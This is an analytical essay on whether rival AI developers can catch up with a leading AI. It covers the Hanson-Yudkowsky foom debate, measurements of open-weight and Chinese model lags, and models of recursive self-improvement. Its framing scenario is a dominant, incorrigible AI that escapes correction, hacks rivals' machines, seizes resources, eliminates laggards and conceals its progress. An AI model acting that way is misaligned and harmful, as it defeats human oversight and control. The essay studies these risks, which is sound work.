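# Compounding leads and catch-up by copying: judging whether human-built rivals can close on a leading AI

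## What is being weighed, and the terms needed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in capability, and their ranking changes as developers release new ones. The *leader* at a given time is the most capable system, or the developer that owns it. A *laggard* is a system or developer behind the leader, and the *frontier* is the highest capability that any system has reached so far. Forecasters disagree about how the gap between leader and laggards will change once AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. Some expect the leader to pull away for good, while others expect its advances to spread, keeping the laggards close behind, as in most industries.

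The disagreement matters most if the world's most capable AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and no one can any longer correct it or switch it off. Suppose that companies and governments elsewhere keep training their own systems, which so far do what their owners want. While those systems are much weaker, the leader can outplan them, break into the machines they run on and win most contests over resources. Once one of them comes close enough, the leader is no longer safe from it, because it can help its owners find the leader's intrusions, harden networks and design countermeasures.

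A lead is "far enough" when its holder could dominate the world if it chose to. Such a lead is called a *decisive strategic advantage*, and a rival can end it without catching up completely. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book made from a 2008 online debate, touches on the nearest historical example, the brief period when only the United States had nuclear weapons and so held a decisive military advantage over every other country. The Soviet Union ended that monopoly by testing its first bomb in 1949, long before its arsenal matched the American one.

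### Why a dominant AI would mind having rivals

Rival systems need the same chips and electricity, whatever their purpose. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. A rival under human control is a further threat to the leading AI because it restores some of people's power to resist. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps the disputed assumptions in forecasts of AI risk, allows that leading projects might eliminate or absorb the laggards. It treats this as more likely in a race, and more likely still if the leading AI is *incorrigible*, meaning it does not accept correction from people.

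Hanson points out, however, that competitors care less about who wins when they share values or own large stakes in each other. He also expects AIs to respect property rights and the law, because they would depend on the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves. This second argument assumes many AIs of roughly similar strength. An AI far ahead of all others has no peers it must keep the peace with, so the argument is weakest in the case that matters here.

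### How developers make a model

*Training* turns a program with random settings into a capable model by adjusting those settings, billions of numbers called parameters, little by little until the model does well on its training material. *Inference* is running the finished model to get answers or work from it. Both use *compute*, the calculation that chips perform. A leader with many chips can therefore use them to train the next model or to run thousands of copies of the present one as researchers.

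*Reinforcement learning* is a training method in which a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Developers use it partly to get models to write a useful *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step working before an answer. All those attempts take compute, but the resulting traces are only text, and anyone who obtains them can train another model on them.

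### What widens a lead and what shrinks it

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. The quickest version improves only software, through better training methods, better data and better use of compute at inference. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the main delay in this loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a new frontier model, and notes that adjustments after the main training run take much less time. A leader whose model is the best AI researcher available starts each round with an advantage over its rivals. Whether that advantage grows depends on how fast the remaining improvements get harder to find.

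*Industrial expansion* is the growth of chips, power, factories and robots, with AI increasingly doing the building and running. Forethought distinguishes between AI designing better chips, which take many months to reach production, and AI and robots building more chip factories, which takes years. So this force starts slowly. It is also hard to copy, because rivals have to build physical factories. But the gains need not all go to the leading developer. According to Forethought, rapid progress in software alone would favour whoever owns the best algorithms and the existing chips. Growth that needs new chip technology would also benefit Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and growth that needs new factories may benefit China and the Gulf states.

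*Diffusion* is the spread of ideas and methods from the leader through papers, products, staff and spying. The form of life now on Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, whereas the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage. Hanson thinks this is mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Shared standards add to the effect because a stolen or published trick is more useful to a competitor whose system is built along similar lines.

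*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A laggard sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The laggard can do this without the leader's parameters or code, but it needs the outputs, and few are available if the leader doesn't sell access to its model.

Following is also cheaper than leading, because a developer at the frontier pays for every failed experiment, while a *fast follower* waits for others to find what works and then reproduces it. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* argues that if imitation is easier than discovery, many actors should end up with advanced AI, unless progress at the frontier becomes so fast that the leader pulls ahead more easily than others catch up. Copying can bring a laggard closer to the leader, but the laggard needs its own research or resources to overtake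 the leader.

### Months behind and points behind

People who compare AI developers usually say that one is so many months behind another. That is a *time lag*: how long ago the leader had the capability that the laggard has now. The *capability gap* is the difference between the two on a scale of capability. While the leader improves at a steady speed, the two are tied together:

capability gap = leader's speed × time lag

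Suppose the leader gains 10 points a year on some scale and a laggard is six months behind, so the gap is 5 points. Then the leader's research speeds up tenfold, to 100 points a year. If the laggard is still six months behind once that speed has lasted six months, the gap is 50 points, and the two systems may no longer be in the same class. If the laggard somehow held the gap at 5 points, it would be only about 18 days behind.

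This can mislead in both directions. If the lag falls from six months to one while the leader speeds up as above, the gap grows from 5 points to a little over 8, even though the shorter lag sounds like catching up.

The 2008 debate includes an extreme version, with software copies of human brains instead of AI models. If such copies ran a thousand times faster than people, a country with a one-day lead would gain a thousand days of research, nearly three years. Yudkowsky adds that if the first copies ran at a hundredth of human speed, they would give their owner no special advantage.

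The gap matters more than the lag for judging how safe a dominant AI is from its rivals, because the outcome of a contest depends on what each side can do at the time. The lag roughly indicates how long the rivals would need to reach the leader's present position if they progressed as fast as the leader did.

Points on a scale are only a proxy for what a system can accomplish, and sometimes a poor one. A comment on *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of a language model whose accuracy on some test rises from 99% to 99.9%. That might be a small step on the scale, but the better model might be able to plan over a year where the weaker one could plan over a day, and that difference could be decisive in a conflict.

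### Where the dispute comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument for a runaway leader in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

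Good's argument is about machines outpacing people. It leaves open whether one machine or project would also outpace all the other machines. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated mainly this question on their shared blog in late 2008. They used the word "foom" for very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, sells almost nothing, and plans to emerge only when it can take over most industries. The closest real attempt he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key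 insights, and that those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself would escape this dependence because it could improve its own ability to make improvements, whereas human researchers improve their tools but keep the same brains. He also thought that the gains would stay with the AI that made them. AIs with different internal designs would store what they had learned in forms that were useless to each other, so he expected an AI to find it far easier to change its own code than to sell the change to an AI running different code.

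Hanson replied that most technologies start with many incompatible designs and then settle on standards, after which groups that share improvements beat those that work alone. He could imagine the whole AI sector growing very fast, but not one project "zooming vastly ahead of others". He thought the outcome depended mainly on how much of intelligence comes from a few deep insights about design and how much from accumulated detail. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world.

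Parts of both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's positions have since held up poorly. Leading language models now have broadly similar designs and learn from similar text, so the barrier Yudkowsky emphasized most has mostly gone, and distillation works across the remaining differences. Hanson was right about convergence, but he called it "pure fantasy" that one could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and today's models come much closer to that than he allowed. The question of a runaway leader remains open, because secrecy and speed can keep advances local even when designs are compatible. A project that earns more by using an innovation than by selling it has a reason to keep it secret, and *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* predicts that faster growth will strengthen that reason.

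Yudkowsky said that his argument did not need a takeover within a week, and that a foom lasting two years would be enough. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy would be difficult but hardly unheard of. He also observed that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun each other than that AIs as a group will not outrun people. A human-built rival can keep up with the leader and still be of little help to its owners if they can no longer understand or direct what it does.

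An intelligence explosion does not by itself produce a single winner either. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects an intelligence explosion but also expects advanced AI to be spread among many comparable systems. If every project speeds up by the same factor, the time lags between them shrink in proportion to the length of the race, and no project breaks away. Whether the leader breaks away depends on the difference between its speed and the laggards' speed, including what the laggards gain by copying.

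### The order of the judgement

A judgement about a particular leader starts with the present gap, in months and in points. It then needs separate estimates of how much self-improvement and industrial growth add to the leader's speed, and how much the laggards gain from leaked ideas, from the leader's outputs and from skipping its failed experiments. Much of the 2008 debate stopped at whichever of these was most vivid. The estimated gains from copying must then be reduced to account for whatever the leader can do to prevent it. It is worth combining the rates in a model only after that, to see whether the gap widens, holds or closes. The result can then be applied to a dominant AI, which may have ways of holding back its rivals that no company has.

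## Measuring how far behind the laggards are

Most measurements from 2026 put the leading laggards four to seven months behind the frontier. In nearly all of them, the laggards are developers of *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and the leaders are American companies that sell access to *closed* models without releasing the parameters. Almost all of China's leading models are open-weight, so comparisons between China and the United States measure much the same gap. The true gap is probably somewhat longer, mainly because laggards do worse on tests they could not prepare for and leaders delay releasing their models.

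### Looking back and looking ahead

The time lag used so far is *backward-looking*: it counts back to when the frontier had the laggard's present score. A *forward-looking* lag is the time the laggard will need to reach today's frontier. People usually quote the backward-looking lag, because anyone can read it off a list of releases and scores, whereas the forward-looking lag is a forecast. It also depends on the laggard's speed instead of the leader's:

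forward-looking lag = capability gap ÷ laggard's future speed

Suppose the gap is 8 points, the leader has been gaining 15 points a year, and the laggard will gain 12 points a year. The leader was at the laggard's present level 6.4 months ago, but the laggard will need 8 months to reach the leader's present level.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated both lags for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Looking back, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Looking ahead, the trend line for Chinese models reaches the level of Claude Mythos Preview, a leading American model, in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic released it. About three of those months had already passed when Kimi K3 appeared. The forecast's 90% band runs from 8.7 to 14.4 months, but it doesn't account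 for uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score, which is estimated at 161 with a range of 158 to 166.

### The main measurements

These scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of *benchmarks*, or standard tests for AI models, into a single number per model. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope a, which expresses how sharply scores rise with capability. A model with capability C should then score

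1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A fitting procedure picks the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known results, so a model can have an ECI score without results on every test. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, finds that the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier estimate was about 15.

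In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the best score of any model with the best score of any open-weight model, starting from January 2023. Averaged over score levels, open-weight models reached the same score 3.5 months later, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Averaged over dates, the best open-weight score was 7 points lower, with an interval of 0 to 14. At times there was no gap. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

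In its May 2026 update, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the last date on which the frontier model had not been significantly better. To test significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores, counting the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months. The average gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

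Epoch AI said the gap had widened slightly since October. That's weak evidence of a trend, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the averaging method had changed.

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, according to Epoch AI, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. This average is twice the open-weight lag over nearly the same period, but much of the difference comes from the method. Epoch averaged the Chinese lag over days, which gives heavy weight to the 14 months it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. Averaging over score levels gives that episode little weight. Epoch also counted a Chinese model as level only if it came within one ECI point. Part of the difference is real, though, because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models of 2023 and 2024.

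### Why eight points is not four months

Eight points is 6.4 months of progress at 15 points a year (8 ÷ 15 × 12) and nearly seven months at 14 points a year, but the measured lag was four months.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule for ties. An open-weight model counts as level with a closed one that scores a few points higher if chance could plausibly explain the difference. The frontier rises only about 5 points in four months, so the rule in effect removes about 3 of the 8 points. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the lag rose to six months, close to the converted figure. Anyone comparing two published lags should check the tie rule first, since it can change the lag by two months.

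Even with exact scores, measuring in months and in points can give different lags on a given day because releases come in jumps. Suppose the leader scores 150, then 155 after four months and 160 after another four, a rate of 15 points a year. On the day of the last release, a laggard scoring 152 is 8 points behind, or about six months at that rate. The lag is four months if counted from when the leader first passed 152, and eight if counted from the release of the 150-point model, the last one the laggard has beaten. These differences largely cancel over many releases, but a five-month period contains only a few.

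The same example shows a weakness of measuring in months. If the leader had jumped to 180 instead of 160, the gap would be 28 points, but the lag would still be four months. A large jump widens the point gap on the day of release but lengthens the lag only as time passes. Such jumps do happen. On a version of the ECI for cyber tasks, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

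### Later readings

Other organisations have measured the gap, often on cyber tasks, because governments want to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as today's closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) presents its tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Decoder, a news site, reported a comparison by Lyptus Research, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gave a figure for China's lag across dozens of tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* presents its recent findings, including one on how well models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

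| Comparison | Source | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, offensive cyber tasks, 2026 | The Decoder | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.2 overall, June 2026 | CAISI | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, single cyber skills | AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, long simulated cyberattacks | AISI | just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 on the ECI, July 2026 | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
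| Open-weight models, IKEA assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | about 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber tasks, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| China's best models, late 2026 | 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months |

Kimi K3 has two very different lags because the two indexes measure different things. The index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gives a combined 58% of its weight to short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools. scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness well but general capability poorly. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in coding, so judging one domain may require a different lag from judging overall strength.

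Task length also matters. AISI tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than its results on 70 shorter tasks, because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. If laggards do fall further behind on long tasks, short tests will overstate their ability at the kind of work that a conflict with a dominant AI would require.

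These comparisons concern large models that need expensive hardware. According to Epoch AI, models small enough to run on a gaming computer also match the frontier within a year on several measures.

### How long a lead lasts at the top

The leading developers are much closer to one another than to the laggards. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

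The seven-week figure is for how long a model leads, and a company can lead for longer. Some changes of leader were within one company, as when OpenAI replaced o1-mini with o1 and later o3 with o3-pro. Others involved score gaps too small to mean much. In September 2026 the top three scores in Epoch AI's ranking were 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two points is less than two months of progress, and the 90% interval around a single model's score can span 10 points.

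So no top developer has held a long lead since GPT-4's, at least among released models. But the top developers all have enormous computing resources, so their rivalry is poor evidence about whether a developer with far less could keep up.

### What distorts the figures

Developers can raise a model's benchmark score without improving the model as much at other tasks. They may train it on tasks that closely resemble a public test, or fail to remove the test questions from its training data. One sign of this is that the model does better on public tests than on private ones, whose questions its developer has not seen. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to show this pattern. Across nine public and eight private benchmarks in 2026, the best open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

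Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of tests can matter. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, but those included no serious mathematics tests. scaling01 reported that K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems.

Poor hosting may explain some of the extra lag on private tests. Testers who want to keep their questions secret avoid a Chinese developer's own servers and use a copy of the model hosted by another company, where software faults can make its answers slightly worse. Comparing the model's scores across several hosts can reveal the problem, though a small loss of quality is hard to detect. AISI also thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. These errors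 make laggards look weaker than they are, so the true lag between released models probably lies between the public and private figures.

Unreleased models can have the opposite effect, making the published lag too short. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, and GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Laggards also test their models before release, so only the difference in delay matters. If the leader waits three months and the laggard one, the published lag is two months too short. System cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, sometimes give internal dates that allow a correction. Nobody can correct for a model whose existence is secret, and a dominant AI that concealed its progress would not appear in these measurements.

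Benchmarks also *saturate*, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them. A laggard can then seem to have caught up when it is still behind. The obvious sign is several models scoring near 100%. Using harder tests helps, as does stretching the top of the scale, for example by converting each score p into its *logit*, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). This makes a rise from 90% to 95% nearly four times as large as one from 50% to 55%. When scaling01 used logits to translate Artificial Analysis scores into ECI scores, the average error fell by 37%.

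### Whether the gap is narrowing

The case for faster catch-up comes from Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. To deal with benchmark saturation, they divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic), each with its own benchmarks. For each era, they measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began it. In the reasoning era, an updated version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era, which implies about 17 months for the first.

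This halving is less solid than it sounds, because it rests on three eras and depends a good deal on the choice of benchmarks. In Epoch AI's table, the original DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025 scored 139 on the ECI, above the 137 of o1-mini, the better of OpenAI's two reasoning models from September 2024. By this measure, catching up took about four months in the reasoning era, and that time did not halve between the reasoning and agentic eras.

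A laggard can also match the model that opened an era and still be behind the frontier. Three days after Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores more than 6 points higher on the ECI. The leaders now release models more often, every 51 days on average in the agentic era compared with every 120 in the reasoning era. Measured in releases, a laggard that takes 4.8 months to catch up is therefore further behind than one that took 8.5 months before. Cloutier and colleagues add that Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their tests, yet SemiAnalysis still prefers Fable 5 for daily work.

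Some evidence also suggests that the gap is widening. On both public and private benchmarks, the lag of open-weight models was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since. On the trend lines that scaling01 fitted to ECI scores, Chinese models never catch up. Kimi K3's preliminary score of 155.5 is more than 10 points below GPT-6 Astra's, although newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 may have closed part of that gap.

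The best independent evidence that the gap narrowed comes from cyber tasks, where AISI found that open-weight models lagged by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. AISI warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. In October, Epoch measured a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, which suggests that the narrowing has stopped, although Epoch and AISI use different tests.

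Leads are much shorter than GPT-4's was, but there is no good evidence that the overall lag has shrunk since early 2025. For released models in late 2026, a reasonable starting estimate is a gap of 8 to 10 points, or about six to eight months of progress at the frontier's recent speed. An estimate nearer ten months is more reasonable for someone who trusts private tests more than public ones.

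## Estimating how much self-improvement speeds up the leader

By October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and most of the acceleration came from using AI in its research. This is the best single estimate of how much self-improvement now speeds up a leader. A rough calculation from September 2026 puts the effect at about 60% of the strength needed for a runaway, in which each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another improvement at least as large. Both figures are uncertain and seem to be rising.

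### Once round the loop

*Software* here means everything except the chips, including the data, as well as the tools and instructions that developers add to the finished model. *Software efficiency* is how much a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the compute, efficiency has doubled.

In the software version of recursive self-improvement, AI systems do research that makes AI software more efficient, so the same chips can run more or better AI researchers in the next round.

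Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the chips that trained a frontier model in early 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second, because training a model takes far more compute than running it. Forethought expected this to reach many millions of copies within a few years. But each copy may do much less work than a human researcher. If the first AI able to do a researcher's whole job needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of a few thousand experts. Even so, Forethought's rough guess is that software efficiency, which was doubling about every six months, would double every month or two once AI did all the research.

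However, improvements get harder to find. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress is slowing down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in 1.5 months and progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

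### The model and two worked cases

Economists who study innovation use a formula that captures both effects. With A for the level of software efficiency and R for research input, it is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the starting speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 24% if research input stays the same.

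Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A then multiplies the time needed for the next by 2^(β−λ). The ratio λ/β is the *return to research*, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Growth speeds up if r is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1.

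The table starts each case with a first doubling of six months and sets λ at 0.6.

| | r = 1.5 (β = 0.4) | r = 1 (β = 0.6) | r = 0.8 (β = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.7 months |
| Third doubling | 4.5 months | 6 months | 7.4 months |
| Efficiency after one year | 4.5 times | 4 times | 3.7 times |
| Efficiency after two years | 38 times | 16 times | 11 times |
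| Time for ten doublings | 35 months | 60 months | 100 months |

The three cases barely differ after a year, because the jump in speed when AI takes over the research matters more than r early on. With λ at 0.6, ten times as much research input immediately makes progress four times as fast, whatever r is. r becomes important in the second year and decisive after that.

The speedup also depends on how well the AI researchers work in parallel. Forethought's calculation ignores duplicated work, which is equivalent to setting λ at 1. This makes doubling times shorten or lengthen faster than they would if some work were duplicated. If the first doubling takes a month, r = 3 gives later doublings of 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With r = 0.7, they lengthen to 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, so a leader can gain a great deal even while its self-improvement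 is slowing.

These speeds must be converted to ECI points before they can be compared with the measured gap. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use Epoch AI's data to estimate that a model's score rises about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows by a factor of e, roughly 2.7. They assume that doubling software efficiency raises the score as much as doubling compute, which is about 4.5 points. Doublings every six months therefore add 9 points a year. If r is 1, the leader's yearly gain from software stays constant, but if r is 1.5, as in the table, it doubles to 18 points after about two years.

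### Published estimates of r

No one has yet observed AI doing all of its own research, so estimates of r are based on human research. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought collected estimates for several fields, mostly from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
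| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to modern AI. Epoch AI compared the fall in the compute needed to train image recognition systems between 2012 and 2022 with the number of researchers in the field. Its range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate doesn't show whether r is above or below 1. Epoch AI's preliminary work suggested that r was at least as high for language models. The figure for algorithms in general is much less reliable. It comes from dividing a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, which are a poor measure of how many people work on better algorithms.

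Forethought then adjusted the estimates. Most of them track only the compute needed for a fixed result, so they omit new abilities and the gains from better use of a finished model. Either omission could justify doubling r, and Forethought arrived at a range of 1 to 4. It lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop running on a fixed stock of chips, because the historical gains came while compute was growing fast.

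Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1. They take software efficiency to have tripled each year, and assume that research input, mainly staff and compute for experiments, also tripled. But they also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would put r at about 2.1.

These figures make it quite plausible that r is above 1, but they don't establish it. r can't stay above 1 forever, because a fixed set of chips can only do so much, and r must fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Forethought sees no reason for the limit to be just above human level. People learn using far less computation than AI training does, which suggests software still has a lot of room to improve.

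### Whether research can outrun its experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes chips. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might produce far more ideas than they could test.

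The model can include this with one more number. Let s be the percentage by which research input rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, s is 1. If experiments are a bottleneck, s is lower, and growth speeds up only if

r × s > 1

A sensible developer spends more on the inputs that help more, so an input's share of the budget indicates how much it matters. In 2024, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI replaced those researchers while the number of experiments stayed fixed, s would be about one third and r would have to exceed 3.

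Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a method lets someone train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can run experiments on models that good. If each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of useful experiments the same chips can run, s goes back to 1. Better researchers could also waste fewer experiments by catching bugs beforehand and stopping a run once the result is clear. Some improvements, such as better instructions and tools for a finished model, need little compute to test.

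The dispute therefore depends on how large the experiments have to be. Better software reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, but a test that needs the largest model the chips can train always takes all of them. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which suggests that small experiments can often replace large ones. Cunningham and colleagues report contrary evidence from Gundlach and colleagues, who estimated in 2025 that improvements in the main phase of training multiplied efficiency by 2.5 a year for models at frontier scale but by only 1.5 a year for small ones. If the best improvements work only at large scale, a developer with a fixed stock of chips will run out of improvements sooner.

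That pattern may also have arisen because developers expected to have more compute every year, which gave them good reason to look for methods that suit large models and little reason to look for others. AI researchers limited to a fixed stock of chips might look for other methods and do better than the record suggests. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of research labour and experimental compute to measure how far labour can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive. Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 will be hard to narrow until someone runs a direct test, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each.

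Other bottlenecks can make an acceleration short-lived. Suppose that two necessary parts of training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that part's compute to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Similarly, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck in Anthropic's engineering once AI wrote so much of the code. The speed-up then depends on how soon AI can take over the remaining slow step.

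### The time each round takes

When r = 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 46 months. The curve of A against time then has a vertical asymptote, also called a singularity, where A becomes infinite. Researchers who use such models generally expect the formula to describe a period of very steep growth but fail before that point.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that even this steepness depends on the formula's hidden assumption that improvement is continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can help with research. Ord calls the time each round takes the *generation time*. It can be seconds for changes to the tools around a model, months for a new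 training run and decades for a new way of making chips.

If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen in any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so there can be no vertical asymptote, however large the gains per round. An asymptote requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on do this, because they add up to two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit.

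Shorter doubling times don't necessarily mean shorter rounds of improvement. A system that improves tenfold in one three-month round and a hundredfold in the next has a falling doubling time, but it still completes only four rounds a year. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, not the ratio λ/β, but growth accelerates when either is above 1.

Forethought argued that training time would delay a software explosion but not prevent it. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer can finish in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful system. Ord accepts that this can shorten the rounds for a while but thinks it very unlikely that they can get arbitrarily short. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AI takes over the research, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds stop getting shorter, and finally level off.

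Ord's argument implies that a laggard with the same self-improvement loop need not fall infinitely far behind just because it started later. But the leader could still become ten times as fast as before, and Ord warns that the wider gap would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

### What the 2026 measurements show

Benchmarks alone can't show how much AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. The best models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always 15 months later. But reproducing results is only part of research, so the more useful evidence comes from inside AI companies.

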